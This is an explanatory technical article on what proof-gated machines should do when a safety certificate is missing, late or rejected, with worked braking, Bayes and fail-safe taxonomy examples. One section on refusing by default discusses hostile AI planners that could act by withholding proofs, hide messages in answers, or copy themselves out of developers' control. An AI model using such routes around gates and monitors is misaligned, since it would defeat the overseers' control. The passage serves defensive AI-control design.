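# Fallback behavior when a proof-gated device has no valid certificate

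## Devices that act only on a checked certificate

A proof-gated device is a vehicle, robot, plant controller or other machine whose actuators, such as motors, brakes and valves, respond only to commands that come with a certificate the machine has checked. The certificate is either a machine-checkable proof that the command meets a stated safety rule under stated assumptions, or a signed statement that such a proof has passed a check. The idea comes from computer security. Since 2023, some AI researchers have proposed it as a way to let powerful AI systems act in the physical world without trusting them.

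A proof-gated device's fallback is whatever it does when it has no valid certificate for its next command, because the proof is missing, late or wrong. Few proof-gated devices exist, so most of the evidence about fallbacks comes from trains, driverless cars, aircraft and industrial plants, which resemble proof-gated devices to varying degrees.

### Prover, checker and gate

A program called the prover searches for the certificate. It can be large and contain neural networks, and nobody needs to trust it, because a faulty certificate will fail the check. A second program, the checker, tests the certificate. It must be trustworthy, so engineers keep it small enough to verify in full. The actuator moves only if the check passes. Such a gate is fail-closed, meaning it refuses the action when it cannot complete the check.

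The arrangement is useful because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, but a 300-line Python checker can test any one of them in time proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the proof, but not the checker.

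George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the late 1990s. Under this scheme, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's safety policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the idea from programs to single actions. The user fixes a policy, an AI agent supplies an action and a certificate, and a verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation. Software already has similar gates. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker that runs inside an operating system's kernel and vets BPF programs, small pieces of code that users load into the kernel. The checker's correctness proof covers both acceptance and rejection, and shows that the checker frees the memory it took in either case. After a rejection, little else needs to be done because the program does not run.

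For a vehicle, the closest thing anyone has built is a model car. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, fitted a remote-controlled car at one-tenth scale with a LiDAR (a laser range sensor), a main controller and a small checker that they call a monitor. To drive on, the controller has to submit a selection of LiDAR points as evidence that the lane ahead is clear. In their design the sensor signs its readings, so the controller can leave points out but cannot invent any. The monitor then makes three tests:

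- Every point lies at least one stopping distance away.
- The points span the lane from side to side and from top to bottom.
- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size.

If all three hold, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be standing within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked some of the beams.

The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand, and checked the geometrical argument with an automated solver for rows of up to 100 points. They also dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The controller left the confetti out of its certificate, and the monitor still accepted the certificate. When they altered the controller so that it also wrongly left out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the gap between the remaining points was too wide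 and the monitor blocked the action.

The system closely resembles a proof-gated device, but the controller submits evidence rather than a full proof. The proof that such evidence is sufficient was done at design time. The certificate also covers only one hazard and can miss a thin or slanting object.

### Provable contracts and Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the gate to all kinds of physical machines. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it permits an action. They say it could control drones, robots, manufacturing centres and GPUs (the chips that run most AI systems). In their example of stopping a bioterrorist, DNA synthesizers would not operate without a proof of safety, and drone control systems would not let drones fly without one. They also sketch chips that need a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic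 tokens. By halting the supply, the issuer could shut down every AI system that depends on the tokens.

All of this specifies what the hardware must refuse, but Tegmark and Omohundro write little about what it should do next. They do remark that hardware which erases its keys or disables itself under attack could be used to deny service. For most of their examples the omission does little harm. A DNA synthesizer or a GPU without a valid proof stays idle, and a drone that fails to get its proof before take-off stays on the ground. But if the drone's tokens run out at a height of 100 metres, simply stopping is unsafe.

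*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, addresses this case. It describes a family of systems with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The paper suggests monitoring the system in use and disabling the AI when observations no longer fit the world model. But disabling a self-driving car's controller while someone is using the car would not be safe, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup, suited to its domain, that can bring it to a safe state. In the paper's worked example of a driverless car, the backup has its own, more restricted specification, which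 gives it less to achieve, and a world model that makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose approval for a finite period. If the verifier has not approved the AI system again by the end of that period, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. This is closer to the problem of a missing certificate than the passage on monitoring is, because approval can expire even when nothing has gone wrong with the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a shorter period makes each proof easier to find but leaves less time to find the next one. It also mentions an architecture called black-box simplex, which verifies only that a simpler controller could still recover from any state the advanced one leads to.

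These are a few paragraphs in a long research agenda. Neither text works out how to build the backup or what a safe mode would be for a given machine. The main public programme behind the agenda is also unlikely to settle these questions soon. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, from May 2026, its director Ammann explains that international agreement on deploying powerful AI only through such gatekeepers now looks less likely. Cybersecurity now comes first, he writes, and certified combinations of main controller, monitor and backup controller remain a later aim for the programme, which ends in late 2027. ARIA, the British research agency that funds the programme, puts the total budget at £59m on its *Safeguarded AI* page, including £22m for eight cybersecurity projects. It has dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems, though the first-phase projects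 will run to completion.

### Why refusing a command is not the same as doing nothing

A gate can guarantee that the device executes no uncertified command. It does not follow that the device stays safe, and a little control theory shows why. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a machine by the equation

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the machine's state (position, speed and so on), ẋ is the rate at which that state changes, and u is the command. The term g(x)u is the command's contribution. The term f(x) is the drift, meaning what the machine does anyway: a car rolls, an aircraft descends, a reaction vessel goes on heating.

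The gate controls only the input u. When it refuses a command, u still takes some value, which may be zero, the last certified value, or the position to which a spring returns a valve, and the system's own dynamics f(x) continue to act. Someone has to choose that value, and because the choice has physical effects, it needs a safety argument as much as the refused command did.

A driverless car makes this concrete. Suppose that it travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². These numbers are illustrative and describe no particular vehicle. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

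15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m

The stop takes 2.5 seconds. Suppose also that the car needs a new certificate every 0.1 seconds, during which it travels 1.5 m. If a certificate fails to appear, the car is still moving at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 m of clear road to stop. Braking is also a command, so a gate that blocks every uncertified command, with no exceptions and no certified backup command, would block the brakes too, and the car would keep rolling at close to its original speed.

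Software engineers meet a milder version of the problem. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, sets two bounds on what a system can do:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

Here L_min is the set of behaviours the system must be capable of, L_system is the set it can produce, and L_max is the set it may produce. Gopinath notes that an upper bound alone allows a system that refuses every useful task. Such refusals mostly just make a program less useful. But if a car moving at 15 m/s refuses an action without substituting another, it can also violate the upper bound, because the refusal may end in a collision, which L_max presumably forbids.

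Jackson and colleagues nearly make the same point. They remark that a monitor can easily prevent every collision by not allowing the vehicle to move, which is true of a parked car. They also concede that their monitor may intervene against a safe action because a bug kept the controller from assembling a good certificate. Stopping a car whose code has failed seems reasonable to them, but they admit that it "becomes more problematic when safety interventions are themselves risky". Their experiments tested whether the monitor would accept or reject correctly, not whether the stop that followed was safe.

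### Close relatives already in use or on test

Some of the best evidence on automatic takeover comes from aircraft, although their systems let the pilot act without a certificate. In an F-16 with automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot flies without interruption until the system predicts a crash into terrain. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues tested a smoother version on a modified F-16, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. Their software computes whether a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. It blends the pilot's command with that manoeuvre using a weight λ, which ranges from 0 (the pilot's command is unchanged) to 1 (the backup has full control). The aircraft stayed within its limits in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them.

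Like a proof-gated device, the aircraft system always has a backup ready, and its software keeps testing that backup against the aircraft's present state. But a pilot's command takes effect without a certificate unless the system finds a reason to intervene, whereas a proof-gated device needs a valid certificate before it can proceed. These flights therefore show that a machine can hand over smoothly to a backup near a limit, but they don't show how well it would do so at an arbitrary moment because a proof was late.

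Driverless-car researchers have come closer to the default of a proof gate with online verification, in which software checks each planned path while the car is driving. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets out the logic as an induction. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe path. At each step, the planner looks for a desirable path that will leave it with a fail-safe option at the next step too. If it finds none, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous step, so missing approval leads to a definite action that the software has already verified. The evaluation used a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s², a compromise between comfort and how often the car has to fall back. At that rate, the car in the example above would need about 28 m to stop.

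*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* describes a similar safety layer that fits around an existing planner and supplies fallback solutions in critical situations. In these systems, the verifier itself computes where other road users could go, whereas a proof-gated device checks a short proof from an untrusted prover. Engineers must therefore trust a larger component, which also has more to compute. Pek, who works on such planners, judged the online methods then available too slow for software that replans 20 times a second or more. The car in the example requests only ten certificates a second.

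Of the related systems, trains have been in service the longest, and by default they may not move. Under the European signalling system, a train needs a movement authority, which *Movement Authority (MA)*, a glossary entry from the EU's rail agency (ERA), defines as permission to move to a specific location with supervision of speed. ERA's *End of movement authority* defines the far limit as the location to which the train may proceed. A movement authority resembles a certificate in that the train may not proceed without it, but it contains no safety argument for the onboard equipment to check, so the equipment relies on whoever issued it. It also covers a stretch of track, whereas the car's certificate covers a tenth of a second. ERA's *Authorisation for ERTMS train movement* also lists trackside signals and special instructions as ways to authorise movement.

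Even on railways, where stopping is the usual response to doubt, withdrawing a train's permission to move has physical drawbacks. Europe's Rail's *T64 Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) compares two ways for a signaller to respond to an emergency that affects many trains at once. Tripping the trains, which takes all control of movement away from the drivers, wears the brakes heavily, may damage heavy freight trains and makes it slower to get traffic moving again. Lowering the permitted speed leaves drivers in control, so they can avoid stopping somewhere unsuitable.

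## What a missing, late or rejected certificate tells the device

For each command, a proof-gated device needs a certificate that arrives before a deadline, covers the machine's present state and passes the checker. It can fail to get one in three ways:

- The certificate is missing if nothing has arrived by the deadline.
- It is late if it arrives after the deadline, or if it describes a state that the machine has since left.
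- It is rejected if it arrives in time and the checker finds it invalid.

A rejected certificate shows only that one argument for the command's safety has failed. The command may still be safe, just as 7 is still prime if someone gives a bad proof of it. A counterexample is a specific course of events, possible under the certificate's model of the world, in which the command breaks the safety rule. It shows that the command is unsafe, provided that the model is right. A missing, late or rejected certificate does not provide a counterexample. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) apply the same distinction to wheeled robots that must pass through a doorway, turn and stop within a few centimetres of a goal. If their verifier rejects a candidate motion, they count the task as unresolved, not as impossible.

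At the deadline, the device cannot distinguish a certificate that will arrive 50 milliseconds late from one that will never arrive, unless the prover reports that it is still searching or has stopped.

### Causes and first responses

Many causes of a missing, late or rejected certificate have nothing to do with the command. A link can drop, a signing key can expire, or the prover can be using an outdated version of the safety rule. The table lists the main causes and a sensible first response to each. "Certified plan" means the remainder of a plan that the checker has already accepted, which the device can follow until it ends.

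| Cause | What the device can infer | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: the link is down | Nothing about the command; later certificates will probably not arrive either | Continue the certified plan and retry the link |
| Missing: the prover has crashed | Nothing about the command; no certificates will come until the prover restarts | Continue the certified plan and try a spare prover |
| Missing: the search found no proof | The command is more likely than usual to be unsafe, but may only be hard to prove | Ask for a more modest command |
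| Late: the search is slow | The scene is complicated, or the command is close to a safety limit | Continue the certified plan and ask for a more modest command |
| Late: the network is congested | Nothing about the command; other devices may be waiting too | Continue the certified plan and retry less often |
| Late: the state has changed | The command was safe in a state that no longer holds | Discard the proof and request one for the present state |
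| Rejected: the proof is flawed | The prover has a bug or is hostile; the command may still be safe | Retry with another prover, and start the fallback if the flaws recur |
| Rejected: wrong version of the safety rule | Prover and device are out of step, so every certificate will fail | Continue the certified plan while fetching the right version, then start the fallback |
| Rejected: expired key or clock error | Every certificate will fail; if the device's own clock is wrong, so are its deadlines | Start the fallback unless a second clock or a new key settles the matter |
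| Rejected: the signature does not match | Noise has corrupted the message, or someone has tampered with it | Retry once, then start the fallback and alert an operator |
| Counterexample | The command breaks the safety rule in the model | Refuse the command and ask for a different one |

The monitor designed by Jackson and colleagues makes none of these distinctions. To test a version that checks lane markings, they wrote four malicious controllers and ran them in software, using stored dashcam images instead of a live camera. The controllers proposed false lane lines, altered the image or its timestamp, sent old images, or sent nothing. The monitor detected all four and gave the same "stop" signal each time, whether the evidence was false, more than 0.8 seconds old or absent for 0.8 seconds. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of the company STATE16, allows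 a runtime check five outcomes: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a human.

In online verification, the usual response is to continue a certified plan, both for driverless cars and for the robots in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019). Before falling back on a certified plan, the planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* moves the intended acceleration step by step towards the fail-safe one until the combination passes.

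Retrying can fix a lost message, but it rarely helps when a search has failed. Zheng and colleagues ran one version of their planner three times on each of 139 tasks. It obtained a certificate in all three runs on 58 tasks, in one or two runs on 2, and in none on the other 79. A checker that gives the reason for a rejection is more useful than one that returns only "no", because the planner can use the reason to repair the candidate. When the planner had details of how the robot's possible stopping positions overshot the goal, it could adjust the final manoeuvre, and it certified 63 tasks. It certified 52 without any such repair and only 44 when it shifted the manoeuvre blindly, probably because the blind attempts used up search time.

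### Soundness and completeness

How much the device can conclude from the lack of a proof depends on two properties. A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for an unsafe command:

the checker accepts a certificate for command u in state x ⇒ u is safe in x

A prover is complete if it finds an acceptable certificate for every safe command within the time allowed:

u is safe in x ⇒ the prover finds a certificate for u in time

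If certification were both sound and complete, and no messages were lost, a missing certificate would prove that the command was unsafe. Engineers can come close to soundness because the checker is small, but they cannot come close to completeness. A proof search may need more time than the device has, and for sufficiently rich models and safety rules, no algorithm can find a proof for every safe command, however long it runs.

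A cautious world model also reduces completeness, and designers accept this deliberately. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model should over-approximate reality, meaning it should allow for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for some things that could not. The post's example is a screen that rejects any DNA sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell, and so would also reject some useful gene therapies. Soundness depends on the model as well as the checker, because a flawless proof can still certify an unsafe command if the model leaves out something that can happen.

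Poor sensor data has a similar effect. Or describes a conservative check that passes an action only if it meets every constraint in all the states that the sensor readings leave open. In his example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s, reacts within 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m. It needs this much clear floor:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

If something blocks the view so that the robot can rely on only 0.8 m, the check fails. The command may still be safe because the floor beyond may be empty, but nobody could prove that from the available evidence.

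Jackson and colleagues saw this in real driving footage. Their monitor rejected one frame because the right-hand lane line had faded, and also had trouble when queuing cars hid the markings. They point out that a designer willing to rely on faint lines could lower the threshold. The monitor would then produce more certificates, but each would give less assurance.

### How many unproved commands are unsafe

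Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is unsafe, that the checker is sound, and that the prover succeeds on 99% of safe commands. Out of 100,000 commands, 100 are unsafe and none of them gets a certificate. Of the 99,900 safe commands, 1%, or 999, also go without. The share of unproved commands that are unsafe is

100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 9.1%

In general, if p is the proportion of commands that are unsafe and s is the prover's success rate on safe ones, Bayes' rule gives

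P(unsafe | no proof) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The failure to find a proof has raised the probability that the command is unsafe about ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9.1%. Yet ten out of eleven unproved commands are still safe. For even half of them to be unsafe, the prover would have to succeed on about 99.9% of safe commands.

At ten commands a second, the device issues 36,000 commands an hour. About 36 are unsafe and another 360 are safe but unproved, which makes roughly 400 unproved commands an hour, or one every nine seconds. A car that stopped for each one would be useless. The car in the earlier example takes 2.5 seconds to stop and, accelerating at 2 m/s², another 7.5 seconds to return to 15 m/s. On average, the next unproved command would come before the car was back up to speed.

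Failures unrelated to the command make a missing certificate even weaker evidence of danger. If the network also loses 1% of certificates at random, the number of commands without a certificate rises to about 750 an hour, and only 4.8% of them are unsafe. A prover that sends an explicit "no proof found" message lets the device distinguish failed proofs from network losses. After such a message, the probability that the command is unsafe is 9.1%. After a network failure that would have lost any answer from the prover, the probability stays at 0.1%.

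### How often real verifiers fail on safe plans

The assumed success rate of 99% is close to the best measurement from real traffic. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, recorded a human driver on a 17 km route into Munich and afterwards ran their verifier on the driver's inputs. Of four drives, they analysed the one on which the verifier would have stepped in most often. Of 6,157 verification attempts, 101 failed, or 1.64%. They examined each failure by hand and judged 47 to be unsafe and 54 safe. If every plan that passed was safe, the verifier succeeded on 6,056 of 6,110 safe plans, or 99.1%.

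The 54 false alarms had three causes. In 33 cases the model lacked right-of-way rules, so the verifier allowed for other cars turning across the driver's path. Its counterexample in these cases was a collision that could happen only if another driver broke a rule missing from the model. In 14 cases the optimisation software failed to find a fail-safe plan, probably because of numerical errors. The other 7 came from one incident, in which a car ahead turned into a parking area that was not on the map.

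Almost half of the failures were justified, far more than the 9% in the worked example, because about 1 plan in 130 was unsafe. But Pek and Althoff use "unsafe" broadly. In 26 of the 47 cases the driver was following another car too closely, in 3 a pedestrian stepped into the lane, and in 18 the sensor picture was too uncertain to rely on.

Drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so there were about 140 false alarms an hour. These would have been far less disruptive than 140 halts, because each time the car would only have begun a fail-safe plan and left it once a new plan passed. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and cut the car's speed by 30%. This setup is fairly similar to a proof-gated device, although the verifier does its own computing and a human was choosing the commands.

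A failure can also come from the physical model used in the proof rather than from the command. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) describes a simulated car with a formally verified monitor that checks whether each command is permissible and whether the car's motion still fits the model. Across several controllers and a human driver, the command check failed between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time. The model check failed between about 4% and 66% of the time, mostly because the simulator's physics was more complicated than the model. The car never broke its safety rule, which concerned speed limits at waypoints. When the command check fails, the monitor uses a fallback that the proof shows to be safe, but when the model check fails, it brakes without that guarantee.

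Harder tasks produce far more failures. The planner of Zheng and colleagues certified 61 of its 139 doorway tasks within 15 seconds. An ordinary route planner found routes for 119 of the same tasks, but only 13 of those routes led to a certificate in time. Nobody knows how many of the 139 tasks a robot could complete safely, so the 78 tasks that Zheng's planner did not certify can't all be counted as failures on safe plans. At least 7 of them can, because the ordinary planner's routes for those tasks led to certificates that passed the same checker. The time limit had a larger effect. With 5 seconds instead of 15, Zheng's planner certified only 20 tasks, so it missed at least 41 that it could certify with more time. Zheng and colleagues chose tight spaces on purpose, and each task is a whole route instead of a tenth of a second of driving, so their results are weak evidence about failure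 rates on an open road. They do suggest that a proof-gated robot would often lack certificates in cramped buildings.

### The argument for refusing by default

The case for a device that refuses every command without a valid certificate rests on four premises:

1. An uncertified command is too risky to execute.
2. Refusing it leaves the machine safe, or able to become safe.
3. Refusals are rare and come singly.
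4. Nobody can cause them at will.

If all four are true, refusing prevents serious harm and has little downside. The figures above are most directly relevant to the risk of the uncertified command itself.

That risk is greatest when the planner is hostile, or so capable that its supervisors cannot judge its intentions. The estimate of 9% assumes that unsafe commands are accidents that happen once in a thousand. A hostile planner chooses its commands, so no such rate applies. If the gate let uncertified commands through whenever they were probably harmless, the planner could withhold the certificate for a harmful one. One of the malicious controllers that Jackson and colleagues tested only stayed silent, and a monitor that ignored silence would never have sent it a stop signal.

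*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses such planners, AI systems that might manipulate people, copy themselves out of their developers' control or carry out research on their own. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, the post suggests demanding a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This protection depends on nothing happening when the AI declines. If the gate executed uncertified commands, the AI could act by declining to supply a proof.

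Irreversible harm strengthens the case for refusal even when the planner is honest. At a 9% chance of danger, refusal is worthwhile if the possible harm is more than about ten times as bad as a needless refusal, and a release of toxic gas would easily meet that threshold. As Or stresses, a high probability assigned by a model is not a safety certificate, since the model may be confident even though its sensors have misread the world.

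Ordinary learned planners also produce plans that should be rejected. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a driving system in which a fallback layer can replace the trajectory chosen by a machine-learned planner. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but passive behaviour, such as driving too hesitantly, rose by 29.5%. The layer does not require a formal proof, so these figures show the value of checking plans in general, not of certificates specifically.

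The case is much weaker for a competent planner with no hostile intent. In the worked example, 91% of its unproved commands are safe. On the Munich drive, 53% of the unproved commands were safe, and the human driver had already carried out all 101 before the verifier assessed them. Uncertified commands also differ widely in how much harm they could do. A robot arm that creeps away from a person at 1 cm/s and a car that pulls out to overtake may both lack a proof, but only the car is likely to kill somebody. Having a certificate does not remove all risk either. Whenever the simulated car's motion stopped fitting its model, the proof no longer guaranteed the safety of any command, including those that had passed the command check.

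The premise therefore holds as a standing policy towards a planner that cannot be trusted, and for commands whose harm would be irreversible. For other machines, it is false for most uncertified commands. Even where it holds, it justifies refusing the new command, which is a smaller step than halting. A car with a certified plan for the next few seconds can refuse an unproved lane change and follow that plan while the prover looks for an alternative.

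## Safe states, fail-safe design and fail-operational design

A device that refuses an uncertified command still has to reach or stay in a safe state, and its options depend on how near it is to one. A parked car is already in a safe state, while a drone at 100 metres has to fly to one under power, with most of its controls still working. Engineers who build brakes, reactors and aircraft have dealt with this difference for decades, though they disagree about what to call the alternatives.

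### What makes a state safe

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that many publications on automated vehicles used terms such as "fail-safe" without defining them, and that others gave overlapping or conflicting definitions. It defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk here combines the probability and severity of harm, so somebody has to set the level of risk above which a state no longer counts as safe.

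Stolte and colleagues cite Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing, who points out that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. A computer may shut down correctly while the car it was steering keeps rolling. Stolte and colleagues add that deciding whether a state is safe often requires considering neighbouring systems too. For example, a car that pulls over after a fault relies on other drivers to notice it and steer around it.

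Their definition leaves time implicit, but time can decide the matter. Suppose that a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit in any given minute, that the chance on the hard shoulder is 1 in 100,000, and that the highest acceptable chance for the whole stop is 1 in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The lane is then acceptable for one minute. Over an hour the chance of a collision in the lane grows to

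1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

whereas on the shoulder it is still only about 0.06%. The same lane is a safe state if a tow truck is seconds away and an unsafe one if it is not.

Which states are safe and reachable depends just as much on the surroundings. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how automated vehicles prepare for events that may or may not happen. In it, the set of safe states depends on a mode σ, such as "view clear" or "view blocked". When a lorry blocks the view, the safe set shrinks because somebody may be standing behind it, even though nothing about the car has changed. Loss of grip on the road can instead leave the safe set as it was but change which states the car can reach.

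To stay safe, a machine needs a region inside the safe set that it never has to leave. Control engineers call such a region X_inv,σ control-invariant:

for every x in X_inv,σ there is a command u such that f_σ(x, u) is in X_inv,σ

where f_σ(x, u) is the machine's next state. A parked car with its brake on satisfies this with u = 0, so it stays safe even if every computer on board dies. A hovering drone also needs a suitable u at every moment, but that u is never zero. And if the battery charge counts as part of the state, hovering drops out of the region altogether, since no command stops the charge from running down. Hovering is a safe state for ten minutes, perhaps, which is long enough to wait for a late certificate but no place to end up.

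### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the terms between them

Most of the terms in the table below come from Stolte and colleagues. The exceptions are fail-silent, which they reject, and fail-secure, which comes from locks and access control.

| Term | What the system does after a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Gives up its function and goes to a safe state | A train whose brakes come on when its air pipe breaks |
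| Fail-silent | Stops producing any output | A sensor unit that disconnects itself after failing a self-test |
| Fail-secure | Stays locked against unauthorised use | An electric door that stays locked in a power cut |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps its function at reduced performance and stays safe | An engine in limp-home mode, which lets a driver go on slowly |
| Fail-operational | Keeps its function at full performance and stays safe | Flight controls that lose one of several computers |
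| Fail-unsafe | Cannot maintain a safe state | A car that loses its only brake circuit on a hill |

Their taxonomy assigns each set of faults f a number o(f), the system's operability. It is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state and has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A second quantity, p_a(f), is the performance still available, which they compare with p_nom, the performance expected of a healthy system. This gives

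- fail-operational: o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) ≥ p_nom
- fail-degraded: o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) < p_nom
- fail-safe: o(f) = 0
- fail-unsafe: o(f) = −1

Kopetz defines "fail-operational" more broadly, to include any system that maintains a minimal level of service after a failure. This definition, which covers both full and partial operation, is more useful for proof-gated devices because a device that is short of certificates will usually have to slow down or do less.

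Stolte and colleagues drop the term "fail-silent" partly because other writers do not distinguish it clearly from "fail-safe", and partly because silence is itself a signal. When a system that is supposed to report continuously stops, its silence gives information to the systems around it. Jackson and colleagues' monitor, for instance, treated silence from the controller as a reason to stop.

In a fire, a fail-secure door stays locked, which protects the building's contents but traps the people inside, while a fail-safe door unlocks. A proof gate that fails closed is fail-secure, but the machine behind it may or may not be fail-safe.

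All these labels apply only to particular faults. According to Stolte and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, for instance, valves closed when their control circuits lost power, which shut off cooling that a reactor needed. Stolte and colleagues make the same point using sets of faults. If 20 faults can occur, a designer who assumes one fault at a time has 20 cases to examine. Without that assumption there are 2²⁰ − 1 combinations, or about a million, and mishandling any one of them makes the label false for the system as a whole.

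The list of faults for a proof-gated device should include the lack of a certificate and the faults likely to accompany it. For example, a failed power supply can disable both the radio that receives certificates and the sensors that the fallback relies on. Testing the fallback only with everything else working would miss this combination.

The lack of a certificate is also an unusual fault because often nothing is broken, as the false alarms on Pek and Althoff's Munich drive showed. Some of the engineering texts that Stolte and colleagues survey require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until something external, such as a technician, resets it. That is sensible after a brake failure, but a car could not drive normally if it had to wait for a technician after each unproved lane change. A proof-gated device therefore needs at least two kinds of fallback: one that it leaves by itself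 as soon as a valid certificate arrives, and one that it holds until somebody has inspected it.

A component and the system that contains it can also have different labels. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering in which two motors, A and B, push on the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a safety mechanism cuts its torque to zero, which makes motor A fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply only part of it but enough to drive safely. If motor B cannot supply even that much, the car is unsafe even though motor A's safety mechanism worked as designed.

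A proof gate is like motor A. It does its own job correctly by refusing, and the outcome depends on whether something else can take over. The second example is a driverless car whose normal driving software sends two plans at a time, a trajectory to follow and an emergency path with a maximum speed at each point. A separate system called Safe Halt uses the emergency path when the normal software fails. The car doesn't finish its trip, so the vehicle as a whole is fail-safe, but only because its steering and brakes keep working after the fault.

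### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the end state of a fallback is called a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

The definition requires reduced risk, but not necessarily low risk. Stolte and colleagues show that two documents from ISO, the international standards body, interpret it in opposite ways. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the minimal risk condition with the safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. Stolte and colleagues agree with the report that a minimal risk condition is whatever state the car's safety mechanisms produce, and that its risk may exceed the acceptable threshold. For example, a car that brakes to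 a halt in the fast lane at night meets the definition.

New United Nations rules have changed the wording. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two versions, each under a different treaty. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027.

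The UN text uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which has the same initials as "minimal risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate because it doesn't imply that no lower risk was available. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* records one late change, which replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". It also proposes to confirm a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², the same figure the planner in *Tackling Occlusions* used for fail-safe braking.

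Some of these systems rely on a person in the vehicle to take over when asked. If that person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. This is quite similar to a proof-gated device because a missing response triggers the fallback, although the car needs a response from a driver rather than a proof.

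The rules are weaker on where the car ends up. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE noted in *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that the draft would require manufacturers to report a failure to reach the condition when one was necessary. They would not have to report a car that reached it in an unsafe place or caused conflicts with other traffic on the way, and the draft did not define an unsafe place. Anyone who writes a safety rule for a proof-gated car faces the same gap. A proof that the fallback always ends in a standstill is fairly easy to obtain, but it would still hold if the car stopped on a level crossing.

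### How far seven machines are from a safe state

None of the machines below needs a certificate to act, but the comparison still applies to proof-gated devices because gravity, momentum and heat do not depend on why the normal commands stopped. The times are rough estimates that assume the train brakes from 160 km/h at 0.7 m/s², the car starts at 130 km/h, and the multicopter descends from 100 m at 3 m/s.

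| Machine | Nearest safe state | Time to reach it | What must keep working on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on open track | Stopped, with signals holding other trains back | About 1 minute | Brakes; signalling for the trains behind |
| Car in a motorway lane | Stopped on the hard shoulder or in a lay-by | About 30 seconds, against 9 to stop in the lane | Brakes, steering, sensors, lights |
| Multicopter | Landed on clear ground | About 33 seconds | Motors, battery, attitude control, a view of the ground |
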